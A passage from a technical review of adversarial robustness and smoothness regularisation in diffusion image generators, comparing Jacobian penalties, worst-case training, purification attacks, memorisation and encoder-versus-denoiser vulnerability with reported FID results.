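Briglia and colleagues also tested their penalty on training sets with Gaussian noise added to 90% of the images. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2, compared with about 0.5 for the CIFAR-10 images. They measured FID against clean images.

| Training set | Noise | Ordinary DDPM | Penalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 7.2 | 28.68 |
| | 0.1 | 58.05 | 24.70 |
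| | 0.2 | 102.68 | 24.81 |
| CelebA faces | none | 3.49 | 19.83 |
| | 0.1 | 54.90 | 14.54 |
| | 0.2 | 96.03 | 16.53 |
| LSUN bedrooms | none | 9.90 | 57.13 |
| | 0.1 | 53.81 | 44.07 |
| | 0.2 | 95.85 | 44.27 |

The ordinary model accurately learns a distribution in which most images are noisy. The penalised model learns a narrower distribution, which helps when much of the variation is unwanted but hurts when the variation is real. On all three datasets, the penalised model does better after training on noisy images than on clean ones, which supports the idea that added noise makes up for some of the lost variation.

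The benefit was smaller on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, where FID fell from 97.6 to 83.8 at the lower noise level and from 129.4 to 80.3 at the higher one. The version of the penalty that uses random perturbations instead of a search did much worse on CIFAR-10, with an FID of 79.21 at the lower noise level, worse than the ordinary model, and 68.04 at the higher one. The attack results cover only the search version, so they do not show whether the random version, which takes less computation, resists attacks.

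Gaussian noise spread over a dataset is not an adversarial perturbation, because it has no target. Someone who poisons a dataset chooses images to cause a particular failure, and a model that averages away the noise may still learn a planted association between a word and the wrong kind of picture.

Li and Dong (2026), in *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, handle corrupted data without a smoothness penalty by giving less weight to training examples on which the network makes large errors. In the simplest version, an example with a scaled squared error of $m$ gets a weight of $e^{-m/4}$, so an error of 4 reduces the weight to 0.37 and an error of 20 to less than 0.01. Another version reduces the weight slightly faster at large errors. Either version adds less than 1% to the training time, while the worst-case penalty of Briglia and colleagues multiplies it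 by 2.5.

Li and Dong corrupted up to 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images with patches of noise, blur, isolated black and white pixels, or changes in contrast. At 30%, the second version lowered the average FID over three training runs from 93.0 to 77.5. The standard deviations were 29.6 and 19.7, so if the runs are independent, the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 20. A comparison with two conventional robust losses uses a single run in which the new method did far better than its average, scoring 55.1 against their 94.0 and 90.5.

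The reweighting did not harm the model on clean data, where the average FID was 32.4 with it and 35.4 without. That is an advantage over the smoothness penalty, although the two sets of FIDs are not directly comparable. Li and Dong trained a small model briefly and computed each FID from only 5,000 images.

The method depends on corrupted examples having larger errors than clean ones. This is plausible when they are a minority, but at 90% corruption the network would learn to fit them. A poisoner could also choose images that are easy to denoise, and these would keep their full weight. The reweighting also doesn't limit the network's Jacobian, so there is little reason to expect it to protect the sampling steps.

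### Worst-case training without an attacker

Adversarial training can also serve a purpose unrelated to security. During training, the network receives correctly noised images, but during sampling it receives its own earlier output, which contains errors. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, treat these errors as a small unknown perturbation and train against the worst one. Their loss at each noise level is

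$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\left\|\hat\epsilon(x_t+\delta)-\epsilon-\frac{\delta}{\sigma_t}\right\|^2 .$$

Substituting the conversion formula for the denoiser turns the expression inside the maximum into

$$\frac{\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,\|\hat x_0(x_t+\delta)-x_0\|^2 ,$$

so the network has to recover the original clean image from the worst nearby input. Briglia and colleagues require something similar, but they compare the network's two outputs with each other instead of comparing the perturbed output with the clean image.

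Wang and colleagues avoid most of the extra computation usually needed for adversarial training by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. They repeat this three or five times on the same batch. For the same number of weight updates, this was 2.6 times as fast as training with a separate PGD search, and image quality was comparable or better.

Existing models were fine-tuned with adversarial training and compared with models given the same amount of extra ordinary training. The gains were often largest with few sampling steps, where each step introduces more error. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels with five DDPM steps, FID was 78.87 after ordinary fine-tuning and 45.65 after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with 50 steps, the figures were 4.34 and 3.34. The method gave no benefit in a few settings, such as five-step DDPM sampling on CIFAR-10, where ordinary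 fine-tuning did slightly better.

Wang and colleagues also applied worst-case training to a latent consistency model, which generates an image in a few steps, using Stable Diffusion v1.5 as its base. With eight steps, FID fell from 12.62 to 10.68 on 512 by 512 pixel images. Worst-case training is therefore practical for a text-to-image model the size of Stable Diffusion v1.5.

This method improves unattacked images, while the penalty of Briglia and colleagues spoils them. The size of the perturbations may explain much of the difference. With the settings that Wang and colleagues report, a perturbation can reach a total length of at most 2.5. At the highest noise levels, Briglia and colleagues allow a change of about 1 in every pixel value, which for a CIFAR-10 image is a total length of up to 55. Training against small errors makes the denoiser a little more stable near the states that a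 sampler visits, whereas very large errors force it to produce similar outputs for inputs that may come from quite different images.

Wang and colleagues use "robustness" in their title to refer to this mismatch between training and sampling. As Briglia and colleagues point out, the experiments do not demonstrate resistance to attacks. It is reasonable to guess that the model has some resistance to small perturbations, because the training loss includes a search for damaging inputs, but a sampler's own errors, unlike an attacker's perturbations, are not chosen to do harm.

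### Changing the sampler instead of the network

Hong's *Learning to Schedule Resistant to Adversarial Attacks in Diffusion Probabilistic Models* leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts the amount of fresh noise during sampling. It starts from Yang and colleagues' finding that, near the end of sampling, a slight change to the time input can alter the noise prediction a lot.

Hong uses DDIM, a sampler that lets the user choose how much fresh noise to add at each step. Hong argues that a well-chosen amount can stabilise a step with an unreliable noise prediction, because it changes the weight of that prediction in the DDIM formula. Adding more noise increases the net weight rather than simply dampening errors, because the prediction enters the formula twice with opposite signs and fresh noise shrinks only the smaller term. A second, small network uses the current image and time step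 to set the amount for each image separately. Hong trains it by reinforcement learning, with rewards from an automatic image-quality score.

Hong uses the term "adversarial attack" for random noise on the time input, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a maximum size of 0.05. Hong does not search for a damaging value. An attacker would also need control of the sampling loop to change this input.

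The experiments used 500 samples for each setting, from models of faces and of ImageNet images at 64 by 64 pixels. When the noise affected only the last 10, 20 or 30 steps, the learned schedule did about as well as a fixed schedule with no fresh noise. It did better when the noise affected the last 40, 50 or 60. This is evidence that a sampler can partly compensate for an unstable network under random disturbances, but the experiments did not test a smoothness penalty or an optimised attack.

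### Gradient masking

A defence can defeat an attack without making the model more robust. If the defence makes the gradient vanish, point the wrong way or change at random, PGD fails even though damaging perturbations still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it is why a defence needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of how the defence works.

A smoothness penalty could itself cause gradient masking. If it flattens the network around a training point, the gradient at that point may not reveal a steep region nearby. A single-step attack would miss that region, but an attack with several steps and several random starts would be more likely to find it.

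The results of Briglia and colleagues show a small sign of this. With 250 steps under attack, the penalised model's advantage shrinks as the attack improves. Its FID is 39% of the ordinary model's under the single-step attack, 41% under PGD and 45% under PGD with averaged gradients. With all 1,000 steps under attack, however, its FID stays between 52% and 53% of the ordinary model's for all three attacks.

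### How purification lost much of its apparent strength

Diffusion models have already been used to defend image classifiers, and stronger attacks later undermined the strong claims made for them. In diffusion-based purification, the defender adds noise to an incoming image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to the classifier. The noise should mask the adversarial perturbation, and the diffusion model should restore a normal image. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

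*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) traces how robustness estimates for DiffPure, the best-known diffusion-purification defence, changed with the evaluation method while the defence stayed the same. The original evaluation used a standard set of attacks with estimated gradients and gave a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. The attack another group recommended, PGD with full gradients averaged over noise draws, gave 46.84%, and a further re-evaluation gave 45.83%. When researchers fixed the random noise and gave the attacker full knowledge of it, the estimate fell to 16.8%.

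Kang, Song and Li (2023) explain in *DiffAttack* why the early attacks were weak. Purification runs a deep network hundreds of times, so the gradient has to pass through thousands of layers and may vanish or explode. Storing everything needed to compute the gradient takes too much memory, and the random noise makes the gradient unstable.

The attack adds a loss term at many intermediate steps to push the image in the denoising process away from its counterpart in the noising process. It stores only the intermediate images and recomputes the calculation one short segment at a time, which cut memory use more than tenfold. Compared with the best earlier attacks, it lowered robust accuracy by over 20% on CIFAR-10 and over 10% on ImageNet.

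Randomness is harder to deal with. Liu and Wei purified the same image with different noise draws and found that the resulting changes had an average correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.93 when they fixed the noise and varied the image slightly. The noise had about 170 times as much effect on the output's variance as the small differences between inputs. Attackers can't completely remove the masking by averaging over many draws, because the direction they find works moderately well for all of them but may be far from the best one for the draw the defender uses.

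Whether the 16.8% figure is the fair one depends on what the attacker can know. Drawing fresh noise in secret makes the attacker's job harder, and researchers still disagree about how to count that benefit. But the benefit comes from the secrecy of the noise, not the stability of the network, so a test of smoothness should separate the two.

Purification provides some real protection. With the noise fixed, it shrank a cloud of perturbed images from a radius of 1.004 to 0.241. Liu and Wei found that the amount of shrinkage predicts the remaining robustness, and they attribute the shrinkage to scores that point towards the data. In directions where clean images do not vary, the score has steep negative slopes that erase disturbances. A penalty on the score's Jacobian would flatten these slopes and so could weaken purification, while a penalty on the denoiser's Jacobian should preserve or strengthen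 them. These predictions follow from the Gaussian calculation, and Liu and Wei did not test them.

### How strong were the attacks on smoothed models?

The likelihood attack by Yeats and colleagues avoids the main problem with purification, because the probability-flow equation is deterministic and the attacker's gradients pass through all of it. But the search was small, with 20 rounds of PGD on 100 small images, and memory limited each graphics processor to one image at a time. A longer search with several random starts might do more damage to every model, and the penalised model's advantage of 0.095 bits per dimension is small enough that it could disappear or grow.

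Briglia and colleagues took the two most obvious precautions by using the penalised network's own gradients and averaging over noise, but their search is still limited. Each of the 20 PGD steps is a twentieth of the size limit, so a pixel whose perturbation starts near zero reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout.

A more serious limitation is that the attack is chosen only for its effect one step ahead, and later steps may erase the change it causes. An attacker targeting the finished image would prefer a smaller change that later steps amplify, such as a push towards the boundary between two kinds of picture. For the same total interference, such an attack could damage both models more and might narrow the gap between them.

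Attacks on other uses of diffusion models suggest that an attack works better when it accounts for more of the diffusion process. *DIA* (2025) attacks deterministic inversion, in which an editing program runs the sampler backwards to find the noise that corresponds to a photograph. It reports success with perturbations chosen for their effect on the whole path from image to noise. Kang and colleagues likewise got better results by measuring damage at steps spread evenly over the process than by measuring it only at the beginning or the end.

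The memory-saving method that Kang and colleagues used should also let an evaluator attack a smoothed sampler through all its remaining steps. The evaluator could fix the noise draws, compute gradients of the damage to the finished image through those steps, and compare the resulting attack with random noise of the same size. This would be slow but feasible on CIFAR-10 images.

Training compute is the main obstacle to testing larger models, which Briglia and colleagues leave to future work. To reduce the compute needed, they tried applying the penalty only during the last 100 epochs of training on CelebA. With 90% of the training images noisy, this gave FIDs of 23.3 and 25.8 at the two noise levels, compared with 14.54 and 16.53 when they applied the penalty from the start. This kept most of the denoising benefit, but they report no attacks on the fine-tuned models.

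## What does smoothness do to sample quality when nobody attacks?

A little smoothing often improves the images a diffusion model generates, but more makes them worse. A perfectly trained network with unlimited data would already output the exact score, so a penalty could only make it less accurate. A penalty that helps must therefore correct a defect in a real network or sampler, such as overfitting, unfinished training or errors that build up over the sampling steps.

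### Errors that build up during sampling

Ning and colleagues, in *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, use the term exposure bias for the mismatch between a network's training inputs and the sampler's own imperfect output. To measure it, they added noise to real images up to a chosen step and had the model remove the noise. FID was 0.983 when the model had 100 steps to undo and 3.544 when it had all 1,000. Exposure bias does not account for all of that rise, because a lightly noised image still shows most of the original.

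They then tried three ways of smoothing the noise prediction, so that small input errors would cause smaller output errors. The results are for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 sampling steps. Spatial FID is a variant of FID that accounts for where features appear in the image.

| Training | FID | Spatial FID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.99 | 4.76 |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm | 2.80 | 4.41 |
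| Penalty on the size of the weights | 2.82 | 4.61 |
| Extra input noise, same noise target | 2.76 | 4.05 |

Ning and colleagues prefer extra input noise because it scored best, takes two lines of code and adds no training time. The Jacobian penalty was too slow for them to use on larger datasets. The three FIDs are too close to rank the methods with confidence.

Input noise helped more in other settings. On face photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, it lowered FID from 9.65 to 2.98 with 1,000 sampling steps and from 17.00 to 6.89 with 80. With a deterministic sampler on CIFAR-10, it lowered FID from 14.21 to 10.54 with 10 steps but only from 4.29 to 4.27 with 1,000, so the smoothing there mostly compensated for long steps.

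These results seem to conflict with those of Briglia and colleagues, whose invariance penalty ruined their CIFAR-10 images. Both methods flatten the noise prediction, but at very different strengths. Ning and colleagues make the extra noise a tenth as large as the ordinary noise, which corresponds to $q=0.01$ in the earlier Gaussian calculation. This lowers the slope of an ideal noise prediction by at most 1%. Deterministic sampling from $\sigma=80$ to $\sigma=0.01$ then leaves static with a standard deviation of 0.011 instead of 0.010.

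Their Jacobian penalty is just as weak. Its weight is one millionth, so it flattens an ideal noise prediction by about 1% at a noise level of 0.01 and by less at higher noise levels.

### Handwritten digits and lost detail

Niemann and colleagues trained each of their MNIST models 20 times, so their results show the variation between runs, which is rarely reported. The mean FID was 20.32 without their penalty on the score's Jacobian and 17.02 with it, with spreads of 11.41 and 7.51 respectively. If the spreads are standard deviations, the difference of 3.30 is about as large as its standard error of 3.05, so chance could easily have produced it.

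Coverage, which measures how much of the variety in the real images the generated ones capture, gives stronger evidence. It rose from 85.69 to 87.29, a difference of 2.8 standard errors by the same calculation.

The penalty also removed fine detail from the score. At the lowest noise levels, the ordinary network's score differed sharply between neighbouring pixels, while the penalised network's score looked more uniform, as it does at higher noise. The penalised network's training loss, excluding the penalty term, was also higher at those levels, so it estimated the score less accurately there.

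FID may have missed this damage because Niemann and colleagues computed it from the features of a small digit classifier, which can recognise a 7 whether or not its edges are crisp.

The average FID also improved, to between 16.25 and 18.46, with penalties on the size of the score, on the trace of its Jacobian and on violations of the equation that governs how the noisy distribution changes. Niemann and colleagues infer that the benefit comes from regularisation in general. If so, their FID gain is not evidence that a small Jacobian is good in itself.

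### Better models with steeper denoisers

Graikos and colleagues found that better image generators react more strongly to certain changes in their input. They measured the ten largest eigenvalues of the denoiser's Jacobian, which are the factors by which it stretches its steepest directions. Ordinary power iteration finds only one such direction, so they used a version that tracks ten:

1. Start with ten random vectors.
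2. Estimate the Jacobian's product with each one by finite differences.
3. Make the ten results perpendicular to one another and rescale them to length one, so that they do not all converge on the same direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, and take the lengths of the final products as the eigenvalues.

The eigenvalue comparison covered three latent models trained on ImageNet, using 100 noisy images at each of 19 noise levels. The models were a small transformer, a much larger one, and the larger one with an additional training signal that improves its internal features. Ranking the models by their eigenvalues gave the same order as ranking them by image quality, most clearly at high and medium noise. Their denoising errors were almost indistinguishable.

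Three models are too few to establish a rule, so Graikos and colleagues also changed the eigenvalues during training. To raise them, the program computes the error $e=x_0-\hat x_0$ between the clean image and the network's estimate, shifts the noisy input by $\delta e$, and asks the network for the same clean image again. The output changes by about $\delta J e$, which would cancel the error exactly if

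$$J e = \frac{1}{\delta}\,e .$$

A smaller $\delta$ therefore asks for a steeper response along $e$.

The error $e$ is a good direction to use because the clean image is most uncertain along the leading eigenvectors. For an ideal denoiser, the average squared component of $e$ along each eigenvector is proportional to that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the training mostly strengthens responses that are already large. In a two-dimensional test, strengthening the response in random directions instead made the model sensitive to everything, and it failed to learn the distribution.

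On ImageNet they set $1/\delta$ to a multiple of the network's current response at each noise level, which they call the gain. They also kept only the largest 5% of the error's entries, because shifting by the whole error had a weaker effect. For comparison, they trained models with random perturbations, which penalise the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. The FIDs for the small transformer were:

| Training | FID |
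|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.8 |
| Random perturbations, weight 0.1 | 56.1 |
| Random perturbations, weight 1 | 63.2 |
| Raised eigenvalues, gain 3 | 58.9 |
| Raised eigenvalues, gain 5 | 54.4 |
| Raised eigenvalues, gain 10 | 56.8 |
| Gain 5 and random perturbations of weight 0.1 | 52.4 |

Raising the eigenvalues also lowered FID from 41.1 to 36.8 for a medium-sized transformer and from 60.8 to 55.1 for a convolutional network. All of these models are small and produce mediocre images, so they have room to improve in ways that a stronger model might not.

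Graikos and colleagues caution that eigenvalues alone do not determine quality, because a model that has memorised a few images could have a huge eigenvalue and still score badly.

### The same pattern in flow matching

Many recent image generators use flow matching, which mixes noise and image as $x_t=(1-t)\epsilon+t x_0$, so $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. The network predicts the velocity, or how fast and in what direction the sampler should move $x_t$. The ideal velocity is $(\hat x_0-x_t)/(1-t)$, so a penalty on the velocity's Jacobian again acts on the denoiser indirectly.

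In *On the Role of Strain and Vorticity in Numerical Integration Error*, Tao and Choi (2026) split the velocity's Jacobian into a symmetric part, which pushes neighbouring runs apart or together, and an antisymmetric part, which only rotates them. They fine-tuned a trained CIFAR-10 model for 30 epochs with a penalty on one part or the other. The table gives the FID for different numbers of sampling steps.

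| Fine-tuning | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 49.5 | 26.0 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Symmetric part, weight $10^{-6}$ | 47.1 | 22.2 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Symmetric part, weight $2\times10^{-6}$ | 46.4 | 22.9 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Antisymmetric part, weight $10^{-6}$ | 47.4 | 22.4 | 13.3 | 13.1 |

When the sampler takes few steps, most of the error comes from taking long straight steps through a curved flow, and a smoother velocity reduces it. With many steps that error is small, and the bias from the penalty dominates. Doubling the penalty weight turned a small gain in sample quality into a clear loss, as did fine-tuning for 50 epochs with the smaller weight, which gave an FID of 21.0 at 100 steps.

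The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with this account. The antisymmetric part was already about 31 times smaller than the symmetric part, so penalizing it could remove almost nothing, yet the penalty improved FID just as much. Tao and Choi suspect a side effect of how the program computes the penalty. They ran each setting only once and estimate the noise in FID at 0.5 to 1 point. Their fine-tuning run without a penalty rules out additional training as the cause of the gains, but the experiment does not establish that a flatter velocity caused them.

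Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching*, penalised the spectral norm of the velocity's Jacobian only at chosen stages of generation, during the last 10 of 1,000 training epochs. The penalty applied only where the norm exceeded a set limit. On CIFAR-10, where the unpenalised model had an FID of 3.90, they obtained:

| Range of $t$ with a penalty | Equivalent noise level $\sigma$ | Limit on the norm | FID |
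|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 9 to 2.3 | 4 | 6.47 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 2.3 to 0.67 | 2 | 24.18 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.5 to 0.25 | 2 | 16.04 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.67 to 0.11 | 1 | 29.58 |

Gagneux and colleagues call the model's results with the early penalty comparable to the ordinary model's, although its FID with the penalty is about two thirds higher. They conclude that the network can be smooth early in generation but needs steep slopes in the middle.

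The choice of limits may explain much of the difference. In directions where clean images do not vary, the ideal velocity has slope $-1/(1-t)$, which removes the noise. This slope steepens from −2.5 at $t=0.6$ to −10 at $t=0.9$, so a network held to a limit of 1 there must leave noise in the image. The limit of 2 is also too tight for part of each middle range. The early limit of 4 is well above the 1.4 needed at $t=0.3$, so it restricts only the steeper slopes that separate one possible picture from another.

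The images are consistent with this. Penalties applied in the middle of generation made them noisier, while the early penalty produced clean but different images, sometimes of another class.

Work outside image generation supports the same conclusion. *Flow Mesh* (2026), which models physical fields such as those in engineering simulations, finds that penalising the size of the velocity also reduces a measure of its Jacobian. Accuracy improves only at intermediate penalty weights and collapses at higher ones. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) warns that an arbitrary Jacobian penalty can steer a network towards a trivial solution that hardly responds to its input.

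### Do weak penalties damp only useless responses?

Graikos and colleagues explain their results by saying that mild random perturbations suppress responses to irrelevant noise, while strong ones also suppress variation the model needs. The Gaussian example allows a rough check. Their loss adds $\tau$ times the error at an input with extra noise of standard deviation $\delta$, which has the effect of a penalty on the denoiser's squared slope with weight

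$$m=\frac{\tau\delta^2}{1+\tau} .$$

In a direction where clean data have variance $v$, the penalty multiplies the denoiser's slope by

$$\frac{t^2v+(1-t)^2}{t^2v+(1-t)^2+m} .$$

Taking $\delta=0.5$, as in their random perturbations, the reductions halfway through generation, at $t=0.5$, are:

| Variance of the clean data | Reduction at weight 0.1 | Reduction at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 33% |
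| 1 | 4% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The mild penalty hardly affects the strongest responses, which agrees with the reported finding that the ten largest eigenvalues stayed about the same. The strong penalty greatly reduces responses in directions with moderate variance, which hold much of a picture's content.

The penalty reduces weak responses whether or not they are useful. Later in generation, at $t=0.9$, even the mild weight removes 56% of the response where the variance is 0.01. If that variance comes from real texture, the model loses that texture. In a latent model, a separate decoder supplies some of the fine texture, which may be why Graikos and colleagues still saw better images.

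A trained network also has weak responses that are errors, and reducing those improves the model. The explanation therefore holds only if most of the weak responses in these networks were errors, which nobody has measured directly. Graikos and colleagues examined only the ten leading directions of a latent code with 4,096 values, so we can only infer that the weak directions were suppressed.

The combined model gives some indirect evidence that the two methods act largely on different directions. Raising the leading eigenvalues lowered FID by 5.4, the mild perturbations lowered it by 3.7, and using both lowered it by 7.4, about four fifths of the sum of the separate gains.

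The measurements are consistent with sample quality depending on whether the network's slopes are correct, rather than on whether they are small. An ideal denoiser responds strongly where the clean image is uncertain and does not respond elsewhere. Small networks seem to respond too weakly where the image is uncertain and too strongly elsewhere, so strengthening the leading responses and damping the weak ones can both improve quality. Either change reduces quality when it goes too far, as the strong penalty and the gain of 10 did.

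### Guidance makes a sensitive network more sensitive

Most users of conditional image generators rely on classifier-free guidance, which makes images match a label or prompt more closely. The sampler runs the network with and without the label and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat x_0^{\,\text{guided}}=\hat x_0^{\,\text{no label}}+w\left(\hat x_0^{\,\text{label}}-\hat x_0^{\,\text{no label}}\right) .$$

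The same formula applies to the Jacobians, so a guidance strength of $w=4$ multiplies any difference in slope between the two predictions by four.

Graikos and colleagues found that raising the leading eigenvalues helps less once guidance is on:

| Training | No guidance, 250 steps | $w=1.5$, 250 steps | $w=4$, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.8 | 30.6 | 13.0 |
| Raised eigenvalues | 54.4 | 29.2 | 12.7 |
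| Mild random perturbations | 56.1 | 27.7 | 12.8 |
| Both | 52.4 | 27.1 | 12.3 |

At guidance strength $w=1.5$, the mild perturbations overtake the raised eigenvalues. Graikos and colleagues think that guidance amplifies the network's added sensitivity and lets errors accumulate over the 250 steps. The same sensitivity would let guidance amplify an attacker's perturbation, so a robustness test should use the guidance strength that users choose, since a network that looks stable without guidance may become unstable with it.

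### Why the best images may come from a less robust model

None of these studies attacked a model, but their measurements suggest that an attacker would push along the denoiser's leading eigenvectors, the directions in which disturbances grow most.

The mild random penalty improves images without lowering the leading eigenvalues, and the version with the best FID raises them by design. That model may be less sensitive than the ordinary one to random noise but more sensitive to a perturbation in the worst direction. The strongly penalised model had smaller leading eigenvalues than the ordinary one when Graikos and colleagues measured them with guidance. It is the most likely of the group to resist an attack, but it generates the worst images.

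The extra input noise that Ning and colleagues add probably offers little protection either. By the Gaussian calculation, it reduces the response to a worst-case perturbation by at most 1%, unless the trained network had a lot of spurious steepness to remove.

An evaluator could check these predictions by running one attack on all the ImageNet models and comparing its effect with that of random noise of the same size. FID alone would be a poor measure of damage, because a push along a leading eigenvector tends to turn one plausible picture into another. That could ruin a particular edit while leaving the images as a whole just as realistic.

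### Memorisation

Image generators sometimes reproduce their training images, including photographs of private individuals, and smoothing can reduce this. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image is much closer than the second nearest. An ordinary conditional model produced 128 memorised images in 1,000, while three smoothed versions produced between 4 and 11. The method smooths the score with a temperature setting rather than a Jacobian penalty.

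Ruthotto and Treister (2026), in *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching*, compared penalties on the size of the velocity, on its Jacobian and on its second derivatives, which measure curvature. They worked in one and two dimensions, where they could solve for the best velocity almost exactly without a neural network. This separates the effect of the penalties from the effects of network architecture and early stopping, which also discourage memorisation.

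The size penalty, a relative of the one that Baptista and colleagues studied, did not stop the model from producing near-copies of training points. On a one-dimensional distribution with three peaks, 31% of samples generated with this penalty fell within 0.001 of a training point, compared with 15 to 17% for the other penalties. The Jacobian penalty gave a smooth distribution but flattened the peaks. The curvature penalty was more accurate than the Jacobian penalty on 57 of the 60 training sets with at least 1,000 points.

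Penalising curvature works better because the ideal velocity approaches a straight-line function of its input at the end of generation. A Jacobian penalty discourages any slope, whereas a curvature penalty discourages only bending. Because it allows very steep straight lines, a curvature penalty is unsuitable as a defence by itself.

Ruthotto and Treister also prove that penalising derivatives of order $k$ keeps the learned velocity stable under small changes to the training points, provided that $2k$ exceeds the number of dimensions and the points are in general position. Second derivatives are enough for up to three dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the theorem would require derivatives of order 1,537.

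Smoothing the denoiser could encourage memorisation at some noise levels. Gagneux and colleagues point out that, when the noise is low enough for a noisy input to identify one training image, a perfectly memorising denoiser returns that image for every nearby input. Its Jacobian is then close to zero, while trained networks that produce new images have much larger Jacobians. A smoothness penalty at those noise levels pushes the network's Jacobian towards that of the memorising denoiser.

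Briglia and colleagues nevertheless list reduced memorisation among the benefits of their penalty, which keeps the denoiser's output steady when its input is perturbed. The large perturbations they use may explain the difference, because at high noise these perturbations can move the output towards the average of several training images.

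## Which weaknesses lie outside the score network?

A deployed image generator has several parts, and a penalty on the score network smooths only that network. In a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, the sampler works on the encoder's compressed code, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Separate networks process text prompts, control images and camera images.

In the worst case, the sensitivities of the parts multiply. If $E$ is the encoder, $G$ the sampler and $D$ the decoder, then

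$$\|D(G(E(x+\delta)))-D(G(E(x)))\|\le L_D\,L_G\,L_E\,\|\delta\| .$$

A penalty on the score network can lower only $L_G$. If the encoder enlarges a change tenfold, the sampler has to shrink it tenfold to restore its original size. The sampler also shrinks only changes that make the code improbable. If the encoder maps a perturbed photograph to a plausible code for a different picture, even a perfect denoiser will keep the mistake.

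### Encoder or denoiser?

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, ran three tests of which part of a latent model fails under attack. They first perturbed artworks, anime, landscapes and portraits with three existing methods for protecting images from AI editing. On a common scale, the latent code changed up to ten times as much as the pixels. They then decoded the perturbed codes without any denoising, and the pictures had the same blur or unwanted patterns as the finished edits.

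The third test skipped the encoder and searched for the direct change to the code that would most increase the denoiser's error. The limit on the size of this change was nearly ten times the usual limit for pixels, but the noise predictions still looked reasonable. *DCT-Shield* (2025), which proposes its own protection method, calls the evidence for the encoder's greater vulnerability convincing.

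The third test is the most direct, but an attack can fail simply because the search was poor. Xue and colleagues report that gradients through the denoiser were weak and unstable, which is also a sign of gradient masking.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They used DreamBooth, which teaches Stable Diffusion a new subject from a few pictures, and perturbed the codes of those pictures directly. The decoded training pictures took on an odd style, and the fine-tuned model generated images much like them. The model learned the altered codes without breaking down, whereas perturbations that pass through the encoder can ruin its output.

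Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, tested more directly whether a denoiser can learn distorted codes. They fine-tuned a model on a single image until the model memorised it, then compared the code it generated with the code it had trained on. For nine protection methods and two fine-tuning techniques, the two codes matched about as closely for protected images as for clean ones. The test used one photograph, but it supports the view that the damage happens before diffusion begins.

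Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*. For each of eight modules in Stable Diffusion 1.5, they searched for the change to a photograph's pixels that most altered the module's output. They used 100 photographs with five editing prompts each. The table gives results for some of the modules. The CLIP score measures how well an edit matches its prompt, and the last column gives the structural similarity between that edit and the edit of the clean photograph.

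| Module attacked | CLIP score | Similarity to unattacked edit |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, convolutional (ResNet) blocks | 29.89 | 0.270 |
| Denoiser, feed-forward layers | 31.72 | 0.290 |
| Denoiser, self-attention | 32.37 | 0.305 |
| Encoder | 33.82 | 0.485 |
| Decoder | 34.14 | 0.509 |
| None, random noise | 34.18 | 0.510 |
| None, clean photograph | 34.74 | 1.000 |

All these perturbations passed through the encoder, whichever module the search targeted. The experiment therefore shows that targeting the denoiser's internal features is effective, but not that the denoiser would fail if it received a nearly correct code. The encoder attack was also unusually weak. It did little more damage than random noise, while an encoder attack in Salman and colleagues' experiment did far more damage than random noise. For inpainting, where the model redraws only part of a picture, Zhang and colleagues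 found the encoder and the convolutional blocks about equally vulnerable.

These studies suggest that small image perturbations do most of their damage through the encoder, and that attackers can do more damage by also taking the denoiser into account. A penalty on the denoiser alone would not stop the encoder from enlarging these perturbations tenfold.

The decoder is a smaller concern for image editing, but it can fail too. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) describes small changes to a latent code that spoil the decoded image. Training the decoder on noisy codes may protect against this, and it can also help without an attack. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), it lowered the FID of generated images from 16.14 to 8.38 for one encoder but made reconstruction of real images slightly worse.

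### Do pixel-space models avoid the problem?

Pixel-space diffusion models are a natural comparison because they have no encoder between the photograph and the denoiser. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, attacked three latent models and three pixel-space models, using PGD to maximise each model's denoising error. They then edited the perturbed images with SDEdit, which adds noise to an image and lets the model remove it. The table gives the rise in FID compared with edits of clean images, for three limits on the change to each pixel.

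| Model | Type | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent | 70 | 134 | 181 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent | 68 | 134 | 181 |
| DiT | latent | 36 | 55 | 89 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixel | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixel | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixel | 2 | −3 | 1 |

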